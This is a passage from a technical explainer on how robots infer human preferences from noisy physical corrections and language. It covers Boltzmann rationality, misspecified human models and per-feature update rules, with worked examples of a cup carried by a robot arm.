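A smaller version of the problem exists inside the Boltzmann model, even when people follow the model exactly. The formula contains β and the reward only as a product, so doubling every feature weight and halving β changes nothing that a learner could observe. Take the person who gives closeness to the table a weight of 1 and an upright cup a weight of 2, which scores the robot's planned path at 2.2, the tilted push at 2.3 and a level push at 2.7:

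| Weights (closeness, upright) | β | Leaves the cup | Lowers it tilted | Lowers it upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| 2, 4 | 1 | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| 0.45, 0.89 | 4.47 | 20% | 25% | 55% |

The usual remedy is to fix the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For weights of 1 and 2, the length is √5, or about 2.24. Fixing the length at 1 leaves only the bottom row, so β has a single value. The ratio between the weights was already determined without this constraint, and picking the best path requires only that ratio.

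But fixing the length is a convention, so a low β can still mean either that a person is clumsy or that they don't much care. Someone indifferent to the cup will push it about almost at random and get the same low β as someone with a shaky hand. Comparing β between two people therefore assumes that they care equally overall. Comparing one person's β for pushes with their β for choosing between videos is safer, if the same reward function underlies both.

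*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives exact conditions for recovering both the feature weights and the players' rationality from behaviour in competitive games where players choose in a Boltzmann-like way. When the length of the weight vector is known, behaviour determines both if and only if the players aren't choosing uniformly at random and the features vary independently enough. If the assumed length is wrong, the method still recovers the features' relative importance.

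Corrections can easily fail the condition about features. Suppose every push that brings the cup 0.5 closer to the table also reduces its uprightness by 0.2. Each push changes the reward by 0.5 × (closeness weight) − 0.2 × (upright weight). Weights of 1 and 2 give a gain of 0.1, but so do weights of 0.2 and 0. The learner can't distinguish someone who cares about tilt twice as much as height from someone who doesn't care about tilt at all. The same problem arises with emails if every warmer greeting is also longer.

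Tasks with several steps add another ambiguity, even when the learner knows β. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour in these tasks identifies the reward function only up to a term that depends on the situation the person is in. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities is itself a reward function that explains their behaviour perfectly. This is harmless for a single choice. If someone lowers the cup upright 51% of the time, tilts it 31% and does nothing 19%, the logarithms give rewards of −0.68, −1.18 and −1.68, which are the true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 with 1.68 subtracted from each.

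Over several steps, the logarithm also includes the value of where each action leads. A person might raise the cup early on because there is a laptop further along the route. A robot that uses the logarithm will treat raising the cup as good in itself, and will keep raising it after someone has put the laptop away. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that reward functions which fit the observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment.

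The ambiguity gets worse if β varies from one choice to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a comparison between two options like this:

log-odds of choosing A = default tendency + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

Attention corresponds to β. If it is constant and there are no default tendencies, it only rescales the rewards. If it varies, a 50–50 split can mean that two drafts are equally good, or that they differ by one important word that hurried readers miss. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because any reward function fits the choices if the default tendencies can take any value.

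Varying attention can also cause the wrong option to be ranked first. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but the standard Boltzmann fit ranks B above A.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from language models. No set of scores can represent preferences that are partly circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern in 15,001 votes, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce circular preferences.

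### What repetition can do

Suppose a person edits their emails intending to leave the formality unchanged, but each edit raises it by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging sixteen edits cuts the random error to 0.4 ÷ √16 = 0.1, but the bias stays at 0.2.

| Edits | Random error | Bias | Typical total error | How often a 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
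| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 48% |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 2% |

The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. The last column assumes that the learner calculates its interval from the random error alone, without accounting for the bias. After one edit, the interval is wide enough to include the true value despite the bias, but after sixty-four it is so narrow that it nearly always misses the true value.

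The learner can estimate the 0.4 scatter in the person's errors from how much repeated edits vary around their average, even if it has no idea what the person wanted. But it can't tell how much of the 0.2 average is preference and how much is bias, because "wants slightly more formal emails" and "wants no change but drifts towards formality" predict the same edits, however many the learner sees.

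Even without bias, finding out which of two options is better can take many repeated comparisons. Xing derives a minimum number. If the options' rewards differ by 0.5 and the learner accepts a 5% chance of error, it needs at least 14 comparisons when attention is 1, and nearly 1,300 when attention is 0.1.

### When the learner is wrong about the person

Real systems handle these ambiguities by making assumptions about people, and some false assumptions do far more damage than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies mistakes about which options a person was choosing from. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

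The experiments used simulated people, who showed a robot a path across grids containing lava and a goal worth 2 points. Each person chose the best path from their own list of options, and the robot interpreted that choice using a different list. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right list, averaged over 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
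|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, and the high average in the bottom row comes from a few very bad trials, one with a regret of 24.7. In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of the truth. This could happen with the cup if a stiff arm let the person lower it only at a tilt of 20 or 40 degrees, and they chose 20. A robot that assumed the options were 0, 10 and 20 would infer from this choice that the person likes tilt. An email tool can make the same mistake if it offers two poor rewrites and treats the one the person accepts as their choice among all possible wordings.

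Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That is reasonable for avoiding disasters, but a longer list can still mislead the learner. This happened when the list wrongly included a level push, although the arm's joints allowed only a tilted one.

A list of options can also mislead by containing the same option many times. The Boltzmann model treats every path as a separate option, however alike two paths are. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 77 people online. When participants chose between one good route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, 47.5% chose left. Other participants saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41% chose left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23%, while the alternative model, LESS, which divides each option's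 weight by the number of similar options, predicted 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from what people did.

The same flaw distorts what a learner concludes from a correction. With β = 1 and one path of each kind, a tilted push moves the learner to 62% confidence that the person wants the tilt, and a level push moves it to 62% confidence that they want only a low cup. If the learner's list contains nine nearly identical tilted paths and one level path, a tilted push moves it only to 53%, while a level push moves it to 71%. The difference comes only from how the designer sampled the paths. Dividing each path's weight by its number of near-duplicates restores both figures to 62%. The problem is probably worse for text, because a sentence can be reworded in many ways but left unchanged in only one.

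Bobu and colleagues also had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. They checked how much the robot's conclusions changed when it compared the same demonstration with different random samples of paths. On the task of avoiding a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10 to 100 paths, and about equally consistent ones with 300 or more. When the robot pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment could measure consistency but not accuracy.

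*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to how accurate a model of human error has to be. The pessimistic answer is a proof that, when actions can vary continuously, as pushes do, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner's model predicts and still lead it to a badly wrong reward function. The proof alters the imagined person's behaviour at precisely the actions the learner happened to see, and real people are unlikely to err in exactly those places.

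The optimistic result needs an extra condition. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive to the person, raising the reward further must never make it attractive again. Then:

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × (gap between the model and the person)

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, the limit is 0.4. Halving the gap halves the limit to 0.2, so improving the model is worthwhile.

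Tests with simulated biases followed this pattern. Hong and colleagues also collected play from ten people in a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash short of the pad. The learner's error fell steadily as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards an imitation of how they played. But the learner only had to infer a single number, the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that behaviour picks out one reward function, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

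In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly modeling an irrational person as Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person was too short-sighted to see a large, distant reward and walked to a small one nearby. The learner, which assumed Boltzmann rationality, inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

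### Replies, and what they assume

One reply is to give people a known goal and measure their errors, as Ghosal and colleagues did to fit β. For the emails that drift towards formality, the learner could ask for sixteen edits that keep the formality unchanged, estimate the bias, and subtract it from the average of sixteen ordinary edits. This removes the bias. Both averages have a random error of 0.1, so the difference has an error of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, down from 0.22. The method assumes that people make the same errors during calibration as at other times. If they take more care when tested and drift by only 0.1, half of the bias remains.

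Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried a more general version. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases moved around a grid, using 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Acting on those inferences earned 89.5% of the available reward on average, compared with 79.7% when they used the same network but assumed that people followed the Boltzmann model, and 67.0% when they assumed that people were perfect. The drawback of this flexibility was that the network could only approximate planning. When the simulated person really was perfect, the network earned 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning method.

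Shah and colleagues also removed the known rewards and had the network learn the wants and the biases together. When they first trained it to plan almost perfectly, which builds in the assumption that people are roughly competent, it earned 86.4%. Without that initial training, it earned only 2.6% but predicted people's actions best. For the perfect simulated person, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, while no other version managed more than 63.6%. A learner can therefore predict behaviour well and learn almost nothing about what the person wants, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

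Another reply is to observe the person in different situations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that combining behaviour from several environments narrows the range of possible reward functions. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows a similar result for one agent observed in two sufficiently different groups. If the cup stops tilting when the person uses an arm with a looser wrist, the tilt was probably a side effect. Similarly, if "signed" disappears only from emails edited on a phone, the deletion was probably a slip.

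This works if the person wants the same things as circumstances change, and if the learner already has some idea of how circumstances affect errors. Without the second assumption, the learner could equally conclude that the person likes tilted cups and that the looser wrist stopped them from getting one. Observing the person in more environments can separate features that vary together in one environment. It can't determine the scale of the weights, because doubling the weights and halving β leaves the predicted behavior unchanged in every environment, and it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

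The remaining option is to state the assumptions about human error openly. A designer might assume that people are roughly competent, which rules out a person who wants the cup tipped over but tries to keep it upright. They might also assume that people seldom want hot drinks tilted. Behaviour can't prove either assumption, but both are far more plausible than their opposites.

People routinely tell each other's mistakes from their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. A colleague who saw "signed" missing from the email to Priya would suspect a slip, because they know what contracts are for. An assistant with the same background assumption would usually be right, though it would annoy the rare person who does want an unsigned contract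 and has to delete the word more than once.

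## Deciding which features of a physical correction were intended

A robot can't separate what people want from how they err by observing behaviour alone, so it has to assume something about how they correct it. Losey and colleagues test the assumption that a person is trying to change only one feature at a time. If a push lowers the cup and tilts it, their robot learns about the height or the tilt, but not both. They compare it with a robot that treats every change as intended. Both robots estimate the path the person had in mind and compare it with the planned one. They differ only in which feature weights they then update.

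### From a push to a path

Losey and colleagues call the path the person had in mind the "intended trajectory", and calculate it like this:

intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

A path here is a list of waypoints, the positions the arm passes through in order. The push is a list of the same length, with the person's force at the current moment and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a given force moves the path, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the movement to the other waypoints. Suppose a path has a fixed start, five waypoints and a fixed end, and someone lowers the cup by 6 cm at the middle waypoint. With the kind of matrix Losey and colleagues use, the five waypoints drop by 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 cm.

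Zhang and Dragan's *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018) treats this as one choice among many. The person moves one waypoint by hand, and the robot looks for the path that differs least from the old one while passing through the new position and keeping the same start and end. The result depends on how the robot measures the difference. If it adds up the squared distances between old and new waypoints, only the corrected waypoint moves, and the drops are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 cm. If it adds up the squared differences in velocity, sudden jumps count heavily, so the waypoints drop by 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 cm. A third option spreads the correction in a bell-shaped curve whose width the designer can set.

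This choice affects how much the robot learns. The drops add up to 6 cm with the first measure and 18 cm with the second, so the same correction counts as three times as much evidence under the second measure that the person likes a low cup. Zhang and Dragan found that updates had to be smaller to work well when the spread was wider.

Spreading can also create incidental changes that the person never made. If a laptop is under the second waypoint, the spread correction lowers the cup 4 cm towards it, and the robot may infer that the person likes cups near laptops. Zhang and Dragan tested this in simulation, with 25 random scenes for each combination of object types and number of objects. Wide spreading worked better in simple scenes, but narrow spreading worked better in cluttered ones, where wide spreading was more likely to change the weights of the wrong features.

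They also had 26 students teach a seven-joint arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. Each student saw the ideal path, then made up to five corrections with each of the first two measures. The velocity measure led to better paths, although the advantage was clear in only one of the two scenes. The students also rated its reconstructed paths as closer to what they had in mind. Smooth spreading is therefore a sensible default only when the table is fairly empty.

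### From a path to feature weights

The robot next adds up each feature along the two paths and subtracts the planned total from the intended one. To turn these differences into new weights, Losey and colleagues start from the Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort. The exact formula requires a sum over every path the person might have wanted, which takes too long to compute while someone is holding the arm. They replace the sum with an approximation around the planned path. The robot then looks for the weights that maximise:

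(reward of intended path − reward of planned path) − (change in weights)² ÷ (2α)

The first part favours weights that make the person's path look better than the robot's. The second part holds the weights near their previous values, and α, the learning rate, sets how loosely. The maximum gives the all-features rule:

new weight = old weight + α × change in that feature

For example, suppose a feature starts with a weight of zero and its value changes by 0.6. With α = 0.5, the new weight w is the one that maximises 0.6w − w², which is w = 0.3, or 0.5 × 0.6.

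Suppose the robot plans its path using one weight for how low the cup is and another for how far the cup tilts, and a positive tilt weight makes it favor paths that tilt the cup. A push that increases lowness by 0.6 and tilt by 0.3 raises the two weights by 0.30 and 0.15. The robot then plans a new path with these weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

The learning rate α has much the same effect here as the rationality coefficient β. If the Boltzmann model includes β, the weights move by α × β × the change, so doubling either α or β doubles the effect of a push. The weights stay the same while the person leaves the arm alone, because the change is then zero. Once an accidental push has given tilt a positive weight, the person can remove that weight only by pushing the arm the other way.

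The derivation assumes that the person's path is better than the robot's, which isn't always true. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote robot control supervised a simulated robot and stepped in when they thought it was going wrong. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. But these figures are for single actions, and a poor action can still be part of a useful correction. The rule also treats each push as separate evidence, an assumption that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops.

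Learning weights has a large advantage over only bending the path. In one simulation, a robot that learned from pushes avoided a laptop on its own after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person. The robot that learns also applies what it learns to new situations. If someone pushes the cup closer to one table, the robot will carry it closer to the next table too, and if the push accidentally tilts the cup, the robot will also repeat the tilt.

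In Losey and colleagues' ten-person study, participants rated the learning robot as more collaborative than the one that ignored their pushes (4.80 against 1.80 on a seven-point scale) but no more predictable (4.70 against 4.90). One participant said that after a hard push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode". This may be because a change in one weight can alter the whole remaining path.

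### Updating only one feature

To find the one feature that a person meant to change, Losey and colleagues first ask what a perfect correction of each feature would look like. The planned path is the best path under the current weights. If the weight of feature i rose slightly, the best path would shift, and the feature totals would shift with it. They call the direction of this shift J:

J for feature i = change in all the feature totals ÷ small change in the weight of feature i

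Real pushes won't match any J exactly, so the robot scores each feature by how well the observed change lines up with its J:

P(observed change, if the person meant feature i) is proportional to exp(|J · observed change|)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The vertical bars remove the sign, because the person may want either more or less of the feature. The robot picks the feature with the highest score.

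Suppose the arm's joints make the cup tilt whenever it goes lower. A small increase in the lowness weight changes lowness and tilt in the proportions 1.0 and 0.5, and a small increase in the tilt weight changes them in the proportions 0.5 and 0.6. The person makes a push that changes lowness by 0.3 and tilt by 0.4:

- score for lowness: 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50
- score for tilt: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.39

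The robot correctly picks lowness, even though tilt changed more, because J includes the tilt that comes with lowering the cup.

Computing J in real time is difficult, however, so Losey and colleagues use a shortcut. They assume that changing a feature's weight mainly changes that feature, which makes J equal to 1 for the feature itself and 0 for the others. The scores are then just the sizes of the changes. This gives the one-feature rule: find the feature that changed most, move its weight by α × its change, and leave the other weights alone. With α = 0.5, the two rules compare as follows:

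| Change in lowness and tilt | All-features rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | +0.30 and +0.15 | +0.30 and 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | +0.15 and +0.20 | 0 and +0.20 |

If the person meant only to lower the cup, the one-feature rule gives the ideal result for the first push but learns only from the accidental change in the second. The all-features rule at least learns something about height from both.

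The shortcut discards the information in J about side effects, which prevented this mistake in the previous example. But the full calculation isn't completely reliable either, because its score depends on the length of J as well as its direction. It therefore favours features whose weights strongly affect the path. If both versions of J in the example had a length of 1, tilt would have the higher score, 0.50 to 0.45.

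Both versions also settle on one feature when the evidence is weak. If the two features are equally likely beforehand, the shortcut's formula gives lowness a probability of 57% after the first push and tilt a probability of 52% after the second. The robot then updates as if it were certain. (Other methods keep track of how uncertain the robot is about each feature.)

The same rule would do badly on the email to Priya if it measured each change by the number of characters changed. The accidental deletion of "signed" was the largest change, so the program would learn only from that.

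### Tests with simulated and real people

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation where a robot carried coffee across a two-dimensional world. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table but didn't care how close it came to their body. They corrected the robot whenever it strayed too far from the path they wanted. When their corrections were perfect, the two rules performed identically.

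The researchers then made the simulated person's pushes noisy and biased, so that the person tended to pull the cup towards themselves while lowering it. With the all-features rule, the robot learned early on to come closer to the person, who then had to undo this. The person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps with the all-features rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule, about a third fewer. The one-feature rule is meant to handle this kind of error, so the simulation shows that the rule can work but not how often real pushes go wrong in this way.

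In the user study, twelve people corrected a seven-joint robot arm as it took a cup from them and put it on a table. In one task, the robot carried the cup at the right angle but too high, and in the other, both the angle and the height were wrong. Each participant tried both tasks with both rules. Losey and colleagues showed participants the path to aim for and told them which rule the robot was using.

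| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-feature rule | Fewer with one-feature rule |
| Final cup angle | Better with one-feature rule | Better with one-feature rule |
| Final height | Worse with one-feature rule | Better with one-feature rule |
| Overall match to the true weights | No significant difference | Better with one-feature rule |

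The one-feature rule did not significantly reduce the time people spent pushing or the force they used. The arm's actual paths were also about equally good overall. One possible reason is that people were holding the arm to the right path while the robot was still learning, so the benefit appeared mainly in what it had learned by the end. Participants did rate the one-feature robot as better at updating what they meant to change and as needing less undoing, but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it.

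The poor result for height is surprising, because correcting a single feature is the case that best fits the rule's assumption. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful in complex tasks, but this doesn't explain why it did worse in the simple one. The two pushes in the earlier table suggest a reason. Suppose someone who only wants the cup lower makes ten pushes, seven like the first and three like the second. If the changes stay the same from push to push, the weights move by these amounts:

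| Rule | Lowness weight | Tilt weight |
|---|---|---|
| All-features | +2.55 | +1.65 |
| One-feature | +2.10 | +0.60 |

The one-feature rule learns much less about the accidental tilt, but it also learns less about height because it ignores the lowering in three of the ten pushes. This matches the pattern in the study, although Losey and colleagues don't report how often the rule chose the wrong feature.

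The study had only twelve participants, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds, so it can't show which rule is better for most people. Telling participants about the rules may also have helped the one-feature robot, since people who know that it learns one feature at a time can correct each feature separately, which a new owner might not do.

### Where the one-feature assumption breaks down

The one-feature rule is mainly meant for features that move together, but it can also fail on them. Suppose that lowering the cup by 0.5 always tilts it by 0.2. Under the all-features rule, the tilt weight stays at 40% of the lowness weight however many pushes the person makes. The one-feature rule removes this bias entirely, because lowness always changes more. But if lowering the cup by 0.5 tilts it by 0.6 instead, the rule updates only the tilt weight.

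Sometimes two features change by nearly the same amount, so the sizes of the changes are little help in working out which one mattered. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of someone dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In one of their tests, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models they tried could learn this from movements of the arm.

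Their solution is to let the person correct the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves the laptop and leaves the cup where it is, the arm's height, speed and posture stay the same, so only the laptop can explain the correction. With these edits, one of the four models learned roughly the right area to avoid. Two others marked too large an area, and the fourth couldn't link the area to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would find it natural to move the laptop.

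The one-feature rule also depends on how the designer scales the features. Suppose a push changes lowness by 0.3 and tilts the cup by 12 degrees. If the tilt feature runs from 0 at upright to 1 at 90 degrees, the change in tilt is 0.13 and the robot learns about height. If it reaches 1 at 30 degrees, because coffee spills by then, the change is 0.4 and the robot learns about tilt. Losey and colleagues scale their features to have the same sensitivity, which is manageable with three features but harder with thirty. Scaling also affects the all-features rule, but there it gradually changes the size of each update instead of switching which feature the robot learns about.

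People also change several features on purpose. Someone might lower a cup and straighten it in one movement, changing lowness by 0.5 and tilt by −0.4. The one-feature rule raises the lowness weight by 0.25 and ignores the straightening. The robot can still learn about the straightening later, because it chooses a feature again at every timestep. After it has learned to carry the cup lower, the person is mostly correcting the angle. This may be why the rule did well when both features were wrong. It would do worse with someone who gives the arm one quick shove and lets go.

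The rule works well when the robot has a few well-scaled features and the person holds the arm long enough to correct them one at a time. When unintended changes are often larger than the intended one, the robot can't rely on the size of a change to identify what the person meant to correct, and it needs another source of information.

### Using context and language

One such source is the situation in which the push happens. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) trained a neural network to sort brief pushes on a seven-joint arm into five intentions: adjust the path, keep a wider safety margin, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. Their main dataset had 500 episodes, with contact lasting 0.53 to 1.98 seconds.

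The network's macro-F1, which averages performance over the five intentions and equals 1 when every answer is right, was 0.583 when it used only the robot's speed and the force of the push. Adding the distance to the edge of the work area raised the score to 0.712, and adding whether the push pointed towards a possible target raised it to 0.841. With all the inputs, including where on the arm the person pushed, the network scored 0.904. Most of the remaining errors confused adjusting the path with keeping a wider margin, which both involve a sideways push.

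This shows how much the surroundings can reveal about a push that is ambiguous on its own. But the network has no category for an accident, so it assigns an intention to every push it detects. The list of intentions is also fixed, and the system doesn't adapt to individual users.

Another source is what people say while they push. In Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues' *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model reads the person's words along with the changes in the features. It marks which features the person was talking about, suggests how far to shift each weight, and gives its confidence in each suggestion. The robot combines these with the push:

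new weight = old weight + (v × change + suggested shift) ÷ (1 + p × v)

Here v is the uncertainty of the language model's suggestion, and p is how strongly the weight resists change. For a relevant feature, p is about 1 ÷ α, and for an irrelevant one it is much larger. When v is large, the formula approaches the all-features rule for the relevant features and leaves the other weights almost unchanged, and when v is close to zero, the robot follows the suggestion.

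Take the push that changed lowness by 0.3 and tilt by 0.4, and suppose the person says "Lower, please." The language model marks only lowness as relevant. It suggests shifting the lowness weight by 0.4 and the tilt weight by 0, with v = 0.5 for both. With α = 0.5, p is about 2 for lowness and might be 200 for tilt:

- lowness: (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.275
- tilt: (0.5 × 0.4 + 0) ÷ (1 + 200 × 0.5) = 0.002

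Two words are enough to correct the mistake that the one-feature rule makes on this push.

Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method with simulated people, measuring the error between the learned and true weights. In one task, an arm had to avoid an obstacle on the way to its goal. In another, a car had to avoid a traffic cone beside a puddle.

| Method | Error with the arm | Error with the car |
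|---|---|---|
| All-features rule | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| All-features rule, limited to relevant features | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| Full method | 0.044 | 0.076 |

Choosing the relevant features roughly halved the error with the car but barely reduced it with the arm. Most of the improvement with the arm came from the suggested shifts, so a robot may need information about how much to change a weight as well as which one to change. The suggestions did just as well there without the push in the formula (0.043), although the language model still received the feature changes caused by the push.

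Real people spoke less clearly. In a driving study with 15 non-experts, participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to a single feature. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. The full method had a significantly lower error than the all-features rule (p = 0.040) or the language model's suggestions alone (p = 0.015). Participants also found it more understandable than the all-features rule, but not significantly easier to use. Abi Nader and colleagues didn't test the one-feature rule, so it's unclear how much language adds to that rule.

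Language also slows the robot down. Recording and transcribing the speech took two to three seconds in these studies, and the two calls to the language model took another 0.8 to 3 seconds. By then, a push as brief as those in Song and colleagues' dataset would be over.

Even with clear instructions, a language model can mark the wrong features as irrelevant. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) reduce the damage from such mistakes. Their robot learns from demonstrations paired with instructions, and a language model marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training adds a penalty if random changes to an "irrelevant" number alter the reward. The reward function can still use that number if the demonstrations support this strongly enough, whereas deleting it would lose useful information whenever the language model was wrong. The method needed up to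 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that use language. Hwang and colleagues did not test it on pushes, but the same kind of penalty could soften the one-feature rule, which ignores every feature except the one that changed most.

When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to the same goal and works out what the person was avoiding. A correction already allows a similar comparison, because the robot knows both the path it planned and the one the person preferred.

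Other systems use language to change the features themselves. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot whose user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the laptop to the robot's features, broadens that feature to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. Demonstrations then determine the features' weights. Broadening helps when the person has a wider concern. In simulated tests where they did, a method that could only add features scored 0.59, where 1 is the best possible behaviour.

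But a language model has to guess how broadly the person's concern applies. *GIFT* (2026), which uses inferred intentions to apply learned rewards to new objects, reports that language models vary unpredictably in how broadly they state an intention. The system also doesn't abstain when it is unsure. If a robot interpreted pushes this way, one push away from a laptop could teach it to avoid that laptop, all electronics, or anything expensive, depending on how the language model described the push.

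## Corrections that none of the robot's known preferences explain

After an ambiguous push, a robot may be unsure which of the preferences it knows about explains the push, such as a lower cup or more distance from a laptop. It may also be unsure whether any of them does, because the person could be correcting something for which the robot has no feature. The all-features and one-feature rules account for neither kind of uncertainty. They adjust a weight by the same fraction of the observed change however much the robot has already learned, and they always attribute the push to a feature the robot has.

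### Which known preference is right

To keep track of how sure a robot is about each preference, Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, use a Kalman filter. This is a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantities are the feature weights, and each correction is a noisy measurement of them. Alongside its estimate of a weight, the robot stores a variance, which is large when it knows little. The update looks like the all-features rule, with a "gain" in place of the fixed learning rate α:

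new weight = old weight + gain × change in the feature

gain = h × variance ÷ (h² × variance + noise variance)

new variance = (1 − h × gain) × variance

The noise variance describes how widely people's corrections scatter around what they intend. The number h is how much the feature changes along the robot's best path when the feature's weight changes. If h and the starting variance are both 1, the gain is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 for a steady-handed person with a noise variance of 0.25, and 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 for a shaky person with a noise variance of 4. A push that increases lowness by 0.5 therefore raises the lowness weight by 0.40 for the steady person and 0.10 for the shaky one.

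The gain also falls as evidence accumulates:

| Push | Gain with a steady hand | Gain with a shaky hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.07 |

With a fixed learning rate, a slip on the tenth push would affect what the robot learns as much as a slip on the first. A gain that falls with each correction avoids this, but a robot with a very low gain is slow to adapt when someone changes their mind. Losey and O'Malley therefore add a little variance before each correction. If they add 0.1 each time, the gain for the steady-handed person settles at about 0.46.

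When the laptop is far from the robot's path, h is zero for the laptop feature, and so is the gain. A push there teaches the robot nothing about laptops. (A robot can also use h to choose situations that draw out informative corrections.)

Tracking the variance is also useful after the corrections stop. Suppose someone has pushed the arm away from a laptop near a table. The robot may be confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure about the table. Losey and O'Malley's cautious robot considers its current weights and versions of them one standard deviation higher or lower, which makes five sets of weights for two features. It then plans for the set whose best available reward is lowest. In simulation, this made the robot avoid areas when it was unsure how the person felt about them.

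Losey and O'Malley compared the filter with the all-features rule using a simulated robot that carried coffee past a laptop and a table, in 48 arrangements of the objects and starting point. The simulated person's errors violated the filter's assumption that errors average out. At each correction, the person found the waypoint furthest from where they wanted it, moved it towards the right place, and left the rest of the path alone. Averaged over 100 runs, the filter still learned the true weights faster and had lower regret. Losey and O'Malley set the all-features rule's learning rate to the filter's average gain, so bigger steps alone don't explain the filter's advantage.

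That bias was mild, however, because the simulated person corrected too little but in the right direction. Someone who tilts the cup whenever they lower it would mislead both the filter and the all-features rule.

The filter also becomes more certain whether or not the corrections make sense. In the steady-handed example, ten pushes reduce the variance from 1 to 0.02 even if they contradict one another, because the variance formula doesn't include what the person did. If a robot has no tilt feature and someone keeps straightening the cup, the filter will grow more certain about weights for height and distance that have nothing to do with the problem.

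### Whether any known preference is right

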